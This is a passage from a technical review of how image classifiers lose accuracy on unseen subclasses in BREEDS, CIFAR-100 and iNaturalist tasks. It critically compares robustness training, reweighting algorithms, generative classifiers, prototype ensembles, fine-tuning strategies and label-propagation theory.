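Su and colleagues repeated the test on the 25 categories, here called ImageNet-25, and on CIFAR-100 with three seen and two unseen subclasses per superclass. They also built a task from iNaturalist, a collection of photographs of plants, animals and fungi labelled by species. Its superclasses are 25 biological orders, each with more than 100 species in the dataset, half of them unseen. Every network started from random weights.

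| Dataset | Model | Source accuracy | Target accuracy | Drop (points) | Relative accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | AlexNet | 72.0 | 37.2 | 34.8 | 0.52 |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 84.7 | 44.8 | 39.9 | 0.53 |
| ImageNet-25 | AlexNet | 80.7 | 51.3 | 29.4 | 0.64 |
| ImageNet-25 | ResNet-18 | 90.0 | 60.0 | 30.0 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet-25 | ResNet-50 | 91.0 | 60.7 | 30.3 | 0.67 |
| ImageNet-25 | ViT-B/16 | 84.1 | 50.1 | 34.0 | 0.60 |
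| ImageNet-25 | ConvNeXt-T | 91.3 | 61.3 | 30.0 | 0.67 |
| iNaturalist | AlexNet | 68.6 | 61.2 | 7.4 | 0.89 |
| iNaturalist | ResNet-18 | 75.6 | 62.8 | 12.8 | 0.83 |
| iNaturalist | ResNet-50 | 76.2 | 63.6 | 12.6 | 0.83 |
| iNaturalist | ViT-B/16 | 65.4 | 56.2 | 9.2 | 0.86 |
| iNaturalist | ConvNeXt-T | 79.5 | 69.6 | 9.8 | 0.88 |

The drop is 35 to 40 points on CIFAR-100, 29 to 34 on ImageNet-25 and only 7 to 13 on iNaturalist. In BREEDS, more accurate architectures keep a larger share of their accuracy. This pattern does not hold on iNaturalist, where AlexNet keeps the largest share, 89%, despite having the second-lowest source accuracy.

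The drop on CIFAR-100 may be larger because of its superclasses as well as its small images. The dataset divides vehicles into two superclasses, with buses and trains in one and streetcars and tractors in the other. If streetcars are left out of training, it is difficult for the network to group them with tractors rather than buses.

Su and colleagues attribute the small drop on iNaturalist to dense coverage. The network trains on 3,427 species, an average of 137 per order, compared with two subclasses per superclass in Living-17. This explanation is plausible, and the best-covered categories of ImageNet-25 support it. The five with more than 25 seen subclasses (dog, bird, clothing, reptile and wheeled vehicle) have drops between 2.7 and 11.0 points, about the same as iNaturalist. Those five categories also have tens of thousands of training images each, but a small drop doesn't require that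 many, since an iNaturalist order has only about 6,800 on average.

Still, iNaturalist differs from the other datasets in too many ways for the comparison to show the cause. Source accuracy is lower, so it has less room to fall, although relative accuracy is higher too. The subclasses are also much finer. Even a specialist can find it hard to tell two species of the same genus apart, while two ImageNet classes usually look quite different. If the species were divided at random and a genus has four in the dataset, an unseen one has at least one seen relative in that genus seven times out of eight. Many unseen species may therefore look almost exactly like something in the training set.

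The relation between coverage and drop isn't consistent across datasets either. ResNet-18 loses 30.0 points on ImageNet-25, which has an average of 15 seen subclasses per category, and 28.7 points on Living-17, which has two. The broader categories of ImageNet-25 may cancel out the benefit of better coverage, but category breadth is another difference that this comparison doesn't control for.

iNaturalist itself would be a good place to test the idea, because its biological ranks give a measure of distance that doesn't depend on any network. An experimenter could train on 2, 10 or 50 species per order, with the same total number of images, and always test on the same unseen species. If the drop with two species per order rose to around 30 points, dense coverage would be the main reason for the small drop. The experimenter could then hold out whole genera or families instead of single species,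 to find out how much of the benefit depends on having a close relative in the training set.

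## Testing whether a training method narrows the drop

Training on more subclasses narrows the drop, but often no more are available. A researcher can then try a different training method on the same source images. In 2020, Santurkar and colleagues tested whether four methods designed to make networks less sensitive to artificial changes in an image, such as noise, also help with new subclasses.

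### Four ways to alter the training images

Each method spoils some kind of visual feature during training, so the network has to rely on others. Ideally, the remaining features are the ones that unseen subclasses share with seen ones, but a method could also spoil a feature that a papillon and a bloodhound have in common.

*Adversarial training* changes each image in the way that most increases the network's error. The change δ has to be small. Its length, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes, can be at most ε. Training then looks for the weights θ that achieve

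min_θ average of [ max L(f_θ(x + δ), y) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ],

where L is the loss on image x with label y. Finding the exact worst change takes too much computation, so Santurkar and colleagues approximated it in three steps. Each step moves the pixels a fixed distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest. If the total change is then longer than ε, the algorithm shrinks it back to that length. They tried strengths of 0.5 and 1, with steps of 0.4 and 0.8.

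People can't see a change of this size. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. If these run from 0 to 1, an evenly spread change of length 0.5 alters each by about 0.0013, or a third of one brightness level on the usual scale of 256. A network that still classifies the changed image correctly can't be relying on patterns faint enough for the change to erase. The three steps also make training take about four times as much computation.

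*Random erasing* blocks out a rectangle covering 2% to 33% of the picture in half of the training images. If the rectangle hides a bloodhound's ears, the network has to recognise the dog by another feature, which a papillon may also have.

*Gaussian noise* adds a random number to every pixel value, with a standard deviation of 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. The total change to an image has a length of about 78, more than 150 times that of the weaker adversarial change, but its direction is random instead of the most harmful one.

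*Stylized training* uses versions of the photographs that keep the shapes but replace the textures with those of paintings. A network that identified dogs by their fur would have to learn outlines instead.

### Results for the four methods

Santurkar and colleagues had limited computing power, so they applied adversarial training, which needs a lot of it, only to ResNet-18 and ResNet-50. They applied the other methods to ResNet-18 and ResNet-34, so only ResNet-18 has results for every method. Each cell below gives source accuracy, then target accuracy.

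| Training method (ResNet-18) | Entity-13 | Entity-30 | Living-17 | Non-living-26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 90.9 / 61.5 | 87.9 / 50.0 | 92.0 / 58.2 | 88.1 / 41.9 |
| Adversarial, ε = 0.5 | 89.2 / 61.1 | 85.7 / 48.9 | 90.4 / 55.8 | 86.3 / 41.0 |
| Adversarial, ε = 1 | 88.5 / 58.5 | 84.2 / 47.7 | 88.6 / 53.9 | 85.2 / 40.2 |
| Random erasing | 91.0 / 62.8 | 88.1 / 50.0 | 93.1 / 59.6 | 88.7 / 43.2 |
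| Gaussian noise | 77.0 / 47.9 | 74.1 / 35.8 | 80.1 / 46.2 | 78.1 / 35.1 |
| Stylized images | 76.9 / 50.2 | 71.0 / 37.7 | 79.2 / 44.0 | 71.4 / 30.6 |

On ResNet-34, random erasing raised target accuracy by 1.4 points on Living-17, its largest gain, and by 0.5 on Non-living-26, but lowered it by 0.7 on Entity-13 and 0.6 on Entity-30. The average over both networks is a gain of 0.6 points. On Living-17, 1.4 points is 24 images out of 1,700, well within the margin of error for the difference between two independent accuracies. Erasing may help slightly, since both networks improved on both Living-17 and Non-living-26, the smaller tasks, but these results can't rule out chance.

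Training with Gaussian noise lowered target accuracy by 7 to 14 points across the two networks, and training on stylized images lowered it by 11 to 16. Source accuracy fell by similar amounts or more, so these methods mostly produced worse classifiers. This is probably partly because the networks trained on altered images but were tested on clean ones. Santurkar and colleagues also suggest that texture may be an important clue in these tasks, especially for unseen subclasses, in which case training on stylized images removes useful information.

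A training method can narrow the drop while lowering target accuracy. On Non-living-26, stylized training reduced ResNet-34's drop from 46.6 points to 40.4, the largest reduction by any method in the experiment. But target accuracy fell from 43.0% to 31.1%, and the drop shrank only because source accuracy fell even more.

### Adversarial training on a larger network

Adversarial training did better on ResNet-50. The last column shows target accuracy after last-layer retraining on images of the unseen subclasses.

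| Task | ε | Source | Target | Drop | Relative accuracy | Target, retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 0 (standard) | 91.5 | 62.5 | 29.1 | 0.68 | 79.3 |
| Entity-13 | 0.5 | 89.9 | 63.0 | 26.9 | 0.70 | 80.1 |
| Entity-13 | 1 | 89.7 | 61.2 | 28.5 | 0.68 | 78.6 |
| Entity-30 | 0 (standard) | 89.3 | 51.2 | 38.1 | 0.57 | 77.6 |
| Entity-30 | 0.5 | 87.5 | 50.7 | 36.8 | 0.58 | 78.9 |
| Entity-30 | 1 | 86.6 | 51.0 | 35.6 | 0.59 | 78.6 |
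| Living-17 | 0 (standard) | 92.4 | 58.2 | 34.2 | 0.63 | 86.0 |
| Living-17 | 0.5 | 90.8 | 56.0 | 34.8 | 0.62 | 87.2 |
| Living-17 | 1 | 89.6 | 54.6 | 35.0 | 0.61 | 85.6 |
| Non-living-26 | 0 (standard) | 88.1 | 41.8 | 46.3 | 0.47 | 76.6 |
| Non-living-26 | 0.5 | 88.2 | 42.6 | 45.6 | 0.48 | 78.8 |
| Non-living-26 | 1 | 86.2 | 41.7 | 44.5 | 0.48 | 76.2 |

The best case is Entity-13 with a strength of 0.5, where the drop shrinks by 2.2 points. Target accuracy rises by only 0.5 points, or about 34 images out of 6,500. The other 1.7 points come from a fall in source accuracy.

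Whether this is an improvement depends on what the classifier is for. Suppose a share p of the images it will have to classify show unseen subclasses, and the rest show seen ones. Its overall accuracy is then

(1 − p) · source accuracy + p · target accuracy.

Adversarial training loses 1.67 points on the first part and gains 0.53 on the second, so it helps overall only if p is above 1.67 / (1.67 + 0.53), or 76%. A biologist who expects one photograph in ten to show a new species would do better with the standard network. The 76% threshold is uncertain, because the 0.53-point gain has a margin of error of about ±1.6 points.

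On Living-17, the same method lowers both source and target accuracy. Target accuracy falls by 2.3 points at a strength of 0.5 and by 3.6 at a strength of 1, and relative accuracy also falls. ResNet-18 shows the same pattern, with drops of 2.4 and 4.3 points. Because accuracy falls for both networks at both strengths, the harm on this task is more believable than the gain on Entity-13.

Across both networks, both strengths and all four tasks, there are 16 comparisons with standard training. Adversarial training narrows the drop in 11 of them but raises target accuracy in only two, both with ResNet-50. A paper that reported only the drop could fairly say that adversarial training helps in most cases, even though it usually hurts target accuracy.

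Santurkar and colleagues conclude that some of these methods have a small but real effect, and that none improves relative accuracy by more than a few percentage points. The largest improvement in their results is only 1.9 points, for the Entity-13 network above.

### Choosing the settings

Santurkar and colleagues say they did not search thoroughly for good settings. They tried two strengths of adversarial training and one setting for each other method. They expect that a better-chosen noise level could match adversarial training, so the poor results for Gaussian noise are weak evidence about noise in general.

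These methods are hard to tune because a researcher can't use target accuracy to choose their strength, and source accuracy is usually highest with no intervention. Across the two networks and four tasks, choosing by source accuracy would select adversarial training only once, for ResNet-50 on Non-living-26, where the difference is less than a tenth of a point.

A better way is to create a smaller version of the problem within the source. On Entity-13, the researcher could set aside two of the ten seen subclasses of each superclass, train on the other eight with the method at several strengths, and measure accuracy on the two held out. The researcher would then use the most accurate strength for a final training run on all ten. On Living-17, this would leave only one subclass per superclass for training, and the best setting for one subclass may not be the best for two. Entity-13 is therefore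 better for developing a method, and Living-17 is more suitable for a final test.

### Do robustly trained networks have better features?

Adversarial training might improve a network's features even if the last layer, trained only on seen subclasses, doesn't use them well. Retraining that layer can detect this. After both networks' last layers are retrained, a ResNet-50 adversarially trained at a strength of 0.5 beats the standard ResNet-50 on all four tasks, by 0.8 to 2.3 points. Santurkar and colleagues take this as evidence that robust training produces features that transfer better to similar images.

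The result doesn't hold for ResNet-18, where the same strength lowers retrained accuracy on all four tasks by 0.4 to 1.8 points. A larger network may have enough capacity to resist adversarial changes and still learn everything else, but two networks are too few to establish this.

Santurkar and colleagues also note that on Living-17 the retrained robust network reaches 87.2%, close to its original accuracy of 90.8% on seen subclasses. But the standard ResNet-50 reaches 86.0% after the same retraining, so adversarial training accounts for only about 1 point of the recovery.

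Retraining also helps to distinguish the two failed methods. On Living-17 with ResNet-18, Gaussian noise lowers target accuracy by 12.1 points before retraining and by 6.1 after it, so about half of the damage was in the final layer. Stylized training lowers target accuracy by 14.3 points before retraining and by 10.6 after it. Most of its damage is therefore in the features, which fits the suggestion that texture matters.

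### Why reweighting has little to work on

Many robustness methods address a different problem, where a network does badly on a group because the group is rare in the training set. *Group distributionally robust optimization*, or GroupDRO, is a well-known example. It minimises the loss on whichever group currently has the highest loss:

min_θ max_g (average loss on group g).

In practice, the algorithm increases the weight of groups with large errors during training. On Living-17 it has no training images of papillons, so the maximum is taken only over groups seen in training, such as bloodhounds and Pekinese. Making a network equally good at those two breeds doesn't directly train it to recognize a third.

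Yang and colleagues included Living-17 in their 2023 comparison of 20 algorithms on 12 datasets. Three of the algorithms require group labels during training, which left 17 for Living-17. The dataset has no attribute labels in the usual sense, so methods that use groups had to treat each superclass as a group.

Yang and colleagues used a ResNet-50. For most of their image datasets they began with a pretrained network, but for Living-17 they trained from random weights, so the unseen subclasses really were unseen. For each algorithm they tried 16 random combinations of settings and kept the one with the best accuracy on its worst superclass, measured on held-out source images. They then repeated the training with three random seeds. These are the accuracies on unseen subclasses, with the reported spread over the three runs:

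| Algorithm | What it changes | Average accuracy | Worst superclass |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReWeightCRT | refits the last layer with class weights | 33.1 ± 0.1 | 9.3 ± 0.3 |
| ReSample | draws equally from every class | 31.4 ± 0.6 | 6.7 ± 1.5 |
| GroupDRO | raises the weight of groups with high loss | 31.1 ± 1.0 | 6.0 ± 1.4 |
| CRT | refits the last layer on class-balanced samples | 31.1 ± 0.1 | 6.3 ± 0.3 |
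| Mixup, LISA | train on blends of two images | 29.8 ± 1.8 | 8.7 ± 1.4 |
| BSoftmax | corrects the output for class frequency | 28.6 ± 1.4 | 6.7 ± 0.7 |
| JTT | trains again with more weight on earlier mistakes | 28.3 ± 1.1 | 5.7 ± 2.2 |
| Standard, ReWeight, SqrtReWeight, CBLoss | nothing, or weights by class size | 27.7 ± 1.1 | 5.7 ± 1.5 |
| CVaRDRO | raises the weight of images with high loss | 27.3 ± 1.6 | 4.0 ± 0.5 |
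| Focal | lowers the weight of easy images | 26.9 ± 0.6 | 5.3 ± 0.3 |
| LfF | uses a biased network to reweight a second one | 26.4 ± 1.3 | 7.0 ± 1.2 |
| DFR | refits the last layer on balanced held-out images | 26.3 ± 0.4 | 6.0 ± 0.9 |
| LDAM | demands a wider margin for rare classes | 24.3 ± 0.8 | 4.0 ± 0.8 |

Three of the reweighting methods have the same results as standard training, to the last decimal. They weight each class according to its size, and all 17 superclasses in Living-17 are the same size, so every weight is equal. Similarly, LISA matches Mixup because it uses attributes to choose which images to blend, and Living-17 has no attributes.

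At the top of the table, ReWeightCRT finished 5.4 points ahead of standard training. Its class weights are all equal too, so the gain can't come from reweighting. It must come from fitting the last layer a second time, or from the settings that the random search happened to find. ReSample draws equally from classes that are already equal in size, which changes almost nothing about training, yet it finished 3.7 points ahead. GroupDRO's lead of 3.4 points is smaller than that. The reported spreads don't show how much results vary with the choice of settings, because Yang and colleagues fixed the settings before they varied the seeds.

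The larger problem is the weak baseline. Yang and colleagues' standard training reached only 27.7%, while on the same subclasses the ResNet-50 of 2020 reached 58.2% and the one Su and colleagues trained in 2026 reached 56.8%. The highest learning rate in Yang and colleagues' search was 0.01, a tenth of the starting rate in 2020, and they describe resizing and centre-cropping the images but no random cropping or flipping. Either could have left the networks badly trained. Short training probably isn't the main cause, because they trained for 30,000 steps, or roughly 50 to 100 passes through the data depending on the batch size, and Su and colleagues needed only 90 passes.

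An ordinary training recipe therefore beats the best of the 17 algorithms by 25 points. The comparison is weak evidence of how these methods would affect a well-trained network, since a method that compensates for a poor recipe may add nothing to a good one. It also doesn't show how the drop changed, because the Living-17 results don't include source accuracy.

Results from the other datasets make the negative conclusion more convincing. Yang and colleagues measured how balancing the data when training the final layer changed worst-group accuracy, averaged over datasets of each type. Accuracy rose by 8.1 points where the main problem was a misleading correlation and by 11.9 points where it was class imbalance, but fell by 0.4 points for attribute generalization, the type that includes Living-17.

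The paper's main results table reports worst-group accuracy for datasets such as Waterbirds, but average accuracy over all superclasses for Living-17. The 27.7% listed for standard training on Living-17 is therefore an average, and its worst-superclass accuracy is 5.7%.

The comparison omits an obvious experiment, which is to run GroupDRO with the seen subclasses as its groups. Living-17 has the labels this requires. The method would then at least keep the network from becoming accurate on bloodhounds at the expense of Pekinese. The effect would probably be small with only two seen subclasses per superclass, so Entity-13, which has ten, would be a better place to try it.

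### Classifying with an image generator

*Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* instead uses *generative classifiers*, which learn how likely an image is given each label and then choose the label that makes the image most likely. An ordinary classifier learns the probability of each label given an image.

The argument for this is that an ordinary network learns little more about a class once its error on the training images is close to zero. If drooping ears are enough to distinguish the training dogs from every other superclass, the network need not learn much else about dogs. A model that has to account for the whole image must also learn about fur, legs and muzzles, and it can use these features to classify a papillon, whose ears stand up. It can be right even if it finds the image improbable for a dog, as long as it finds the image less probable for a fox or a cat.

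The paper uses a *diffusion model*, a network trained to remove noise from images. To classify an image x, the program adds random noise ε to get a noisy version x_t, where t sets the amount. It asks the network to predict the noise once for each label y, and chooses the label with the smallest average error:

ŷ = argmin_y average of ‖ε_θ(x_t, y) − ε‖².

The method is slow because it averages over many noise samples. The main experiments with two classes use 100 noise samples per class. At that rate, classifying a Living-17 photograph would take 1,700 passes through the network, compared with one for a ResNet. The paper describes the amount of computation as impractically high at present.

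An artificial dataset helps show when the approach should work. It has one reliable feature, one shortcut that agrees with the label 90% of the time, and 1,024 noise features. Linear discriminant analysis, a classic generative method, gave the shortcut almost no weight after only 16 training examples. Logistic regression, its ordinary counterpart, relied on the shortcut until it had thousands of examples. But when the reliable feature became four times as variable, the generative method did worse than logistic regression on both ordinary and shifted data. A superclass whose members look very different from each other may be closer to this second case, though the artificial dataset tests a shortcut that fails rather than a new kind of object.

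The generative classifier has higher target accuracy than ordinary classifiers with the same source accuracy on both Living-17 and Entity-30, though the difference is much clearer on Entity-30. The paper shows this only in a chart, and its comparison figures from 2020 include the networks trained with noise and stylized images.

Comparing a generative classifier with those networks could exaggerate its advantage. On Entity-30, ResNet-18 trained with Gaussian noise has a source accuracy of 74.1% and a target accuracy of 35.8%. A standard ResNet-18 has a target accuracy equal to 57% of its source accuracy. With a source accuracy of 74.1%, that ratio would give a target accuracy of 42.1%, about six points higher than the noise-trained network's. So if a generative classifier has a source accuracy in the seventies, it could beat its nearest neighbours on the chart by six points without keeping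 a larger share of its accuracy than a standard network does.

The old training recipe is another problem. On Living-17, the 2026 ResNet-18 scores 1.9 points lower than the 2020 version in source accuracy and 3.2 points higher in target accuracy, so it too would appear above the old trend. The diffusion model's points in the paper's main charts are also snapshots from a single training run, while every other point is a separate finished network. If the BREEDS charts do the same, a fair comparison should include snapshots of a ResNet from the same stages of training.

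The diffusion model also has 395 million parameters, compared with 26 million for ResNet-50. This probably isn't the explanation, because larger ResNets did little or no better on three other datasets. A more serious concern is that the network that compresses images for the diffusion model had already been trained on other data. Replacing it with a simple compression method fitted only to the training set improved results on two of three datasets, but on the third, Waterbirds, accuracy on the worst group fell from 79.4% to 61.7%. Waterbirds consists of natural photographs, like BREEDS, so the same check would be worth doing on Entity-30.

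The idea is still the most promising of those tested on these tasks, because it changes what the network must learn from the source images and needs no examples of the unseen subclasses. It now needs to be compared with ordinary networks trained for the purpose, with the accuracies reported in a table.

### Several prototypes for each superclass

To, Wilson and colleagues (2025), in *Diverse Prototypical Ensembles Improve Robustness to Subpopulation Shift*, keep an ordinary network but replace its final layer. They first train the network in the standard way and freeze it. They then represent each superclass by 15 *prototypes*, which are points in the space of the network's features. An image gets a high probability for a superclass if its features lie close to that superclass's prototype:

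P(y | x) = exp(−D(f(x), p_y)) / Σ_k exp(−D(f(x), p_k)).

Here f(x) is the image's features, p_y is the prototype of superclass y, and D is a scaled distance. Each set of prototypes, one per superclass, forms a classifier, and the final answer comes from averaging the probabilities from all 15 classifiers.

Fifteen identical prototypes would be no better than one, so the method trains each set on a different random selection of held-out images and adds a penalty when prototypes of the same superclass point in similar directions. One prototype for "dog" might then respond to long fur and another to the shape of the head, so an unfamiliar breed would be more likely to be close to one of them.

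To and colleagues report the following accuracies for Living-17, on the superclass where the classifier does worst:

| Training of the frozen network | Ordinary final layer | Prototypes |
|---|---|---|
| Basic recipe | 48.0 ± 1.5 | 54.0 ± 4.0 |
| Stronger augmentation, longer training | 53.3 ± 0.9 | 63.0 ± 1.7 |

The 48.0% baseline again needs explaining. To and colleagues attribute the basic recipe to the comparison by Yang and colleagues, where standard training had an average accuracy of 27.7% and a worst-superclass accuracy of 5.7%, both much lower than 48.0%.

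The figures seem to be for the worst superclass, as To and colleagues label them. Each superclass has 100 target images, so its accuracy in a single run is a whole-number percentage, and an average over three runs must end in .0, .3 or .7. All four figures do. If so, the standard network with the stronger recipe gets at least 53% on every superclass. That is high for a worst superclass, given that the ResNet-50 of 2020 averaged only 58.2% and its accuracy varied widely across superclasses.

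The likely reason is pretraining. To and colleagues say they used a pretrained ResNet-50 for image data. If this applies to Living-17 and the pretraining used ImageNet-1K, the network had already trained on labelled photographs of papillons, ice bears and the other "unseen" subclasses. The table would still fairly compare two kinds of final layer on the same features, but it wouldn't show whether prototypes help with subclasses the network has never seen.

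The size of the gain is also uncertain. With the basic recipe, the 6-point gain is not much larger than the spread between runs. With the stronger recipe, the 9.7-point gain corresponds to about ten photographs in a single superclass, and the worst superclass may differ before and after. To and colleagues found that the method's settings hardly affect results on most datasets, but Living-17 was an exception. Testing the method on a network trained from random weights, and reporting average accuracy on both seen and unseen subclasses, would settle most of these doubts. It would take little time, since fitting each prototype takes only about two minutes.

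### Checking a claimed improvement

These cases suggest what to look for when a paper claims that a training method copes better with unseen subclasses:

1. Look at target accuracy before the drop or the relative accuracy. If it hasn't risen, the method has only made the network worse at seen subclasses.
2. Compare the baseline with known results. On Living-17, a ResNet-50 trained from random weights should reach about 57% or 58% on the target. A much lower figure suggests poor training, and a much higher one suggests pretraining.
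3. Check that the same team trained the baseline with the same recipe and put as much effort into tuning it.
4. Find out how the team chose the settings. Held-out seen subclasses are a legitimate basis for the choice, and target images are not.
5. Check every component for pretraining, including image encoders, and find out which images it used.
6. Make sure that both figures measure the same thing, since papers on Living-17 report both averages and worst-superclass accuracies.
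7. Compare the gain with what a placebo achieves, such as class reweighting on a balanced task, as well as with the margin of error.
8. Look for the same gain on a second network and a second split, such as one with the source and target subclasses swapped.

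## Using images of the unseen subclasses to recover accuracy

None of the training methods above uses images of the target subclasses. But a biologist whose classifier fails on newly catalogued species will often have some photographs of them and can use these to adjust the network. The subclasses are then no longer wholly unseen. If a researcher adjusts a network on some papillon photographs and tests it on other papillon photographs, the result shows how much images of a new breed help, but not how the network would do on the next new breed.

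To test whether adjusting the network on some unseen subclasses helps it classify others, an experimenter would need a third group of subclasses. Entity-13 has ten unseen subclasses per superclass, so the experimenter could adjust the network on five and test it on the other five.

The methods below differ mainly in whether someone has to label the new images. Those that need labels come first because labels make it much easier to recover accuracy.

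### Refitting the last layer

A ResNet-50 turns each photograph into 2,048 numbers, called features. Its last layer scores each superclass with a weighted sum of these features. In last-layer retraining, Santurkar and colleagues refitted only those weights on labelled target images, for 40,000 steps of 128 images each, or about 116 passes through the data on Living-17.

The table shows the target accuracy of networks with standard training. The fourth column gives the share of ResNet-50's accuracy drop that retraining recovered.

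| Task | ResNet-50, before | ResNet-50, after | Drop recovered | ResNet-34, after | ResNet-18, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entity-13 | 62.5 | 79.3 | 58% | 78.1 | 76.7 |
| Entity-30 | 51.2 | 77.6 | 69% | 75.1 | 73.1 |
| Living-17 | 58.2 | 86.0 | 81% | 85.5 | 83.4 |
| Non-living-26 | 41.8 | 76.6 | 75% | 75.0 | 73.5 |

The features therefore separate the superclasses much better than the source-trained last layer does. For example, a network trained on bloodhounds, Pekinese and foxes might treat upright ears as evidence for "fox". That works on the training subclasses but can lead the network to misclassify a papillon, a dog with upright ears. Retraining the last layer can lower the weight on ears and raise the weight on other features that the network already computes.

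Retraining doesn't recover all of the lost accuracy. In Santurkar and colleagues' chart, networks trained entirely on the target images do better than the retrained ones, so the frozen layers must lack some useful features.

The three ResNets have nearly the same target accuracy before retraining, but afterwards ResNet-50 beats ResNet-18 on every task, by 2.6 to 4.6 points. Part of this lead may come from the size of the last layer, since ResNet-18 has only 512 features. But ResNet-34 also has 512, and it beats ResNet-18 by 1.4 to 2.1 points. The deeper networks seem to have better features for the new subclasses, an advantage that the original last layer doesn't use.

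With labels for both unseen breeds, the new last layer can learn to call papillons and Great Pyrenees "dog" even if their features have little in common. The recovered accuracy therefore doesn't show that the network places papillons close to bloodhounds. A useful control would be to regroup the unseen subclasses at random, for example by putting papillons with king crabs, and retrain the last layer on those groups. If accuracy stayed near 86%, the features would be good at separating individual subclasses, and the original result would be little evidence that they capture superclasses.

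Santurkar and colleagues tried 13 learning rates and picked the best one by *test* accuracy, which biases the results upwards, though probably only slightly. On Living-17, the standard error of the retrained accuracy is 0.8 points. If all 13 rates were equally good and their errors independent, picking the highest would add about 1.4 points on average. The real figure should be lower, because every version is tested on the same images and the errors are surely correlated. This bias can't explain a gain of 27.7 points, but it does matter for smaller comparisons, such as the lead of 0.8 to 2.3 points for adversarially trained ResNet-50s after retraining.

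The results also leave out accuracy on the *seen* subclasses after retraining. A last layer fitted only to papillons and Great Pyrenees may classify bloodhounds less accurately. Someone who needs a classifier for both seen and unseen subclasses should retrain on images of both and report accuracy on each.

### Adjusting other layers

Researchers can also adjust layers other than the last. In *Surgical Fine-Tuning Improves Adaptation to Distribution Shifts*, Lee, Chen and colleagues (2022) divided a ResNet-50 into four blocks of layers and a last layer, then adjusted one part at a time while freezing the rest. They used 50 labelled target images per superclass for fitting, or 850 for Living-17, compared with about 44,000 for Santurkar and colleagues.

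| Method | Living-17 | Entity-30 |
|---|---|---|
| No adjustment | 80.7 ± 1.8 | 58.6 ± 1.1 |
| All layers | 92.8 ± 0.7 | 79.3 ± 0.6 |
| Best single block | 93.2 ± 0.3 | 81.2 ± 0.6 |
| All layers, at automatically chosen rates | 93.5 ± 0.3 | 80.6 ± 1.2 |

These are target accuracies with standard errors over three runs. On Living-17, adjusting the best block is only 0.4 points better than adjusting the whole network, which is well within the noise. The 1.9-point lead on Entity-30 is more convincing, at a little over twice its standard error. The method needs more labels than the 50 per superclass, because Lee and colleagues used additional labelled target images to choose the block, the learning rate and the stopping point.

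The last row avoids a separate run for each block. It computes

relative gradient norm = ‖g‖ / ‖θ‖

for each set of weights θ, where g is the gradient, the direction in which the weights should change. Weights with a large ratio get a higher learning rate. The idea is that a large gradient marks a part of the network that needs to change for the new images.

Lee and colleagues report that a block in the middle of the network works best for both BREEDS tasks. They show the ResNet-50 comparison only in a chart, but they give numbers on Living-17 for a second network, CLIP, which is a vision transformer first trained on images and captions from the web.

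| Part of CLIP adjusted | Target accuracy on Living-17 |
|---|---|
| None | 65.6 |
| First layers | 74.6 |
| Block 1 | 75.3 |
| Block 2 | 81.6 |
| Block 3 | 86.1 |
| Block 4 | 82.9 |
| Last layer | 72.6 |
| Everything | 77.3 |

The gain in accuracy here depends heavily on which layer is adjusted. Adjusting block 3 gains 20.5 points, while adjusting the last layer gains 7.0, the least of any option. The usual practice of refitting the last layer may therefore be a poor choice for new subclasses when only a few labels are available.

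Lee and colleagues attribute this to where the change occurs. Fog or noise alters the pixels, so the first layers have to adapt, while a change in how features relate to labels requires a new last layer. New subclasses keep the same kind of pixels and the same labels but combine different features, so the middle layers have to adapt. Adjusting every layer gives the network more freedom than it needs, so it can overfit the few new images and lose useful information it learned from the source data.

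The paper's theory supports only part of this account. It covers a two-layer network, f(x) = v · φ(Bx), where B holds the weights of the first layer, v those of the last, and φ is a simple fixed function. If every input is multiplied by an invertible matrix, a new B can undo the change but a new v may not. If every output is multiplied by a constant, a new v can undo the change but a new B may not. A two-layer network has no middle layer, so only the experiments support the claim about new subclasses.

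The accuracies are also hard to compare with the earlier ones. Lee and colleagues' ResNet-50 started from weights trained on ImageNet, which contains the "unseen" subclasses, and this probably explains why it reached 80.7% on Living-17 before any adjustment. Adjusting the network on the 850 images may partly have recovered features of papillons it had already learned, rather than added new ones.

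### Spreading labels to unlabelled images

Unlabeled photographs are much easier to collect than labeled ones. A camera trap can take thousands of pictures of new species before anyone identifies the animals. *A Theory of Label Propagation for Subpopulation Shift* (Cai, Gao and colleagues, 2021) derives conditions under which a classifier can use such images to extend its labels from seen to unseen subclasses.

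They divide all images into groups, each with a source part and a target part that share the same correct label. There can be many more groups than superclasses. In their example, one group contains poodles eating dog food in the source and Labradors eating meat in the target. The method then has three steps:

1. Train a *teacher* on the labelled source images. In the source part of every group, it must choose the correct label more often than any other, by a margin of at least γ. If it calls 70% of a group's source images "dog" and 20% "fox", the margin is 0.5. It may be wrong about every target image.
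2. For each image x, define a set B(x) of slightly altered versions, such as crops or recoloured copies. A classifier is inconsistent on x if it gives any of these a different label from x. Its *consistency penalty* is the share of images on which this happens, counting source and target equally.
3. Among classifiers with a penalty of at most μ, choose the one that agrees most with the teacher on the source images. The value of μ has to be large enough that the perfectly correct classifier would also qualify.

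The second step uses no labels, so it can include the target images. It spreads labels only if the images in a group are well connected. Two images in the same group are neighbours if their sets of altered versions overlap. The *expansion assumption* requires that, for some c above 1, adding the neighbours of any subset with at most half of a group's images makes that subset at least c times as large, or as large as the whole group if that is smaller.

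Suppose c is 3, and a classifier consistently labels 20% of a group "fox" and most of the rest "dog". The "fox" images and their neighbours must make up at least 60% of the group. Each neighbour outside the 20% shares an altered version with a "fox" image, and the classifier labels that version "fox". It can't label the neighbour "fox" consistently, or the neighbour would already be in the 20%, so it must be inconsistent on at least 40% of the group. A small μ rules this out for any large group, so nearly all the images in such a group must get the same label. Agreement with the teacher on the source part then favours the correct label.

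This leads to the bound

target error ≤ max((c + 1)/(c − 1), 3) · 8rμ/γ.

The remaining symbol, r, is an upper limit on how much more common a group can be in the target than in the source. If every group has the same share of both, r is 1. In that case, with c = 3 and γ = 0.5, the first factor is 3, and the bound is 48% for μ = 0.01 and 4.8% for μ = 0.001. Stronger expansion wouldn't lower these bounds, because the first factor can't go below 3. Weaker expansion, with c = 1.5, raises them to 80% and 8%.

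The theorem is attractive because it doesn't include the teacher's accuracy on the target. The target error goes to zero with μ as long as the teacher has some margin on the source. But the bound is numerically weak. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained without the target images already has a target error of 48.8% on Entity-30, so a bound of 48% guarantees almost no improvement. Cai and colleagues don't report estimates of c, μ or γ for real photographs.

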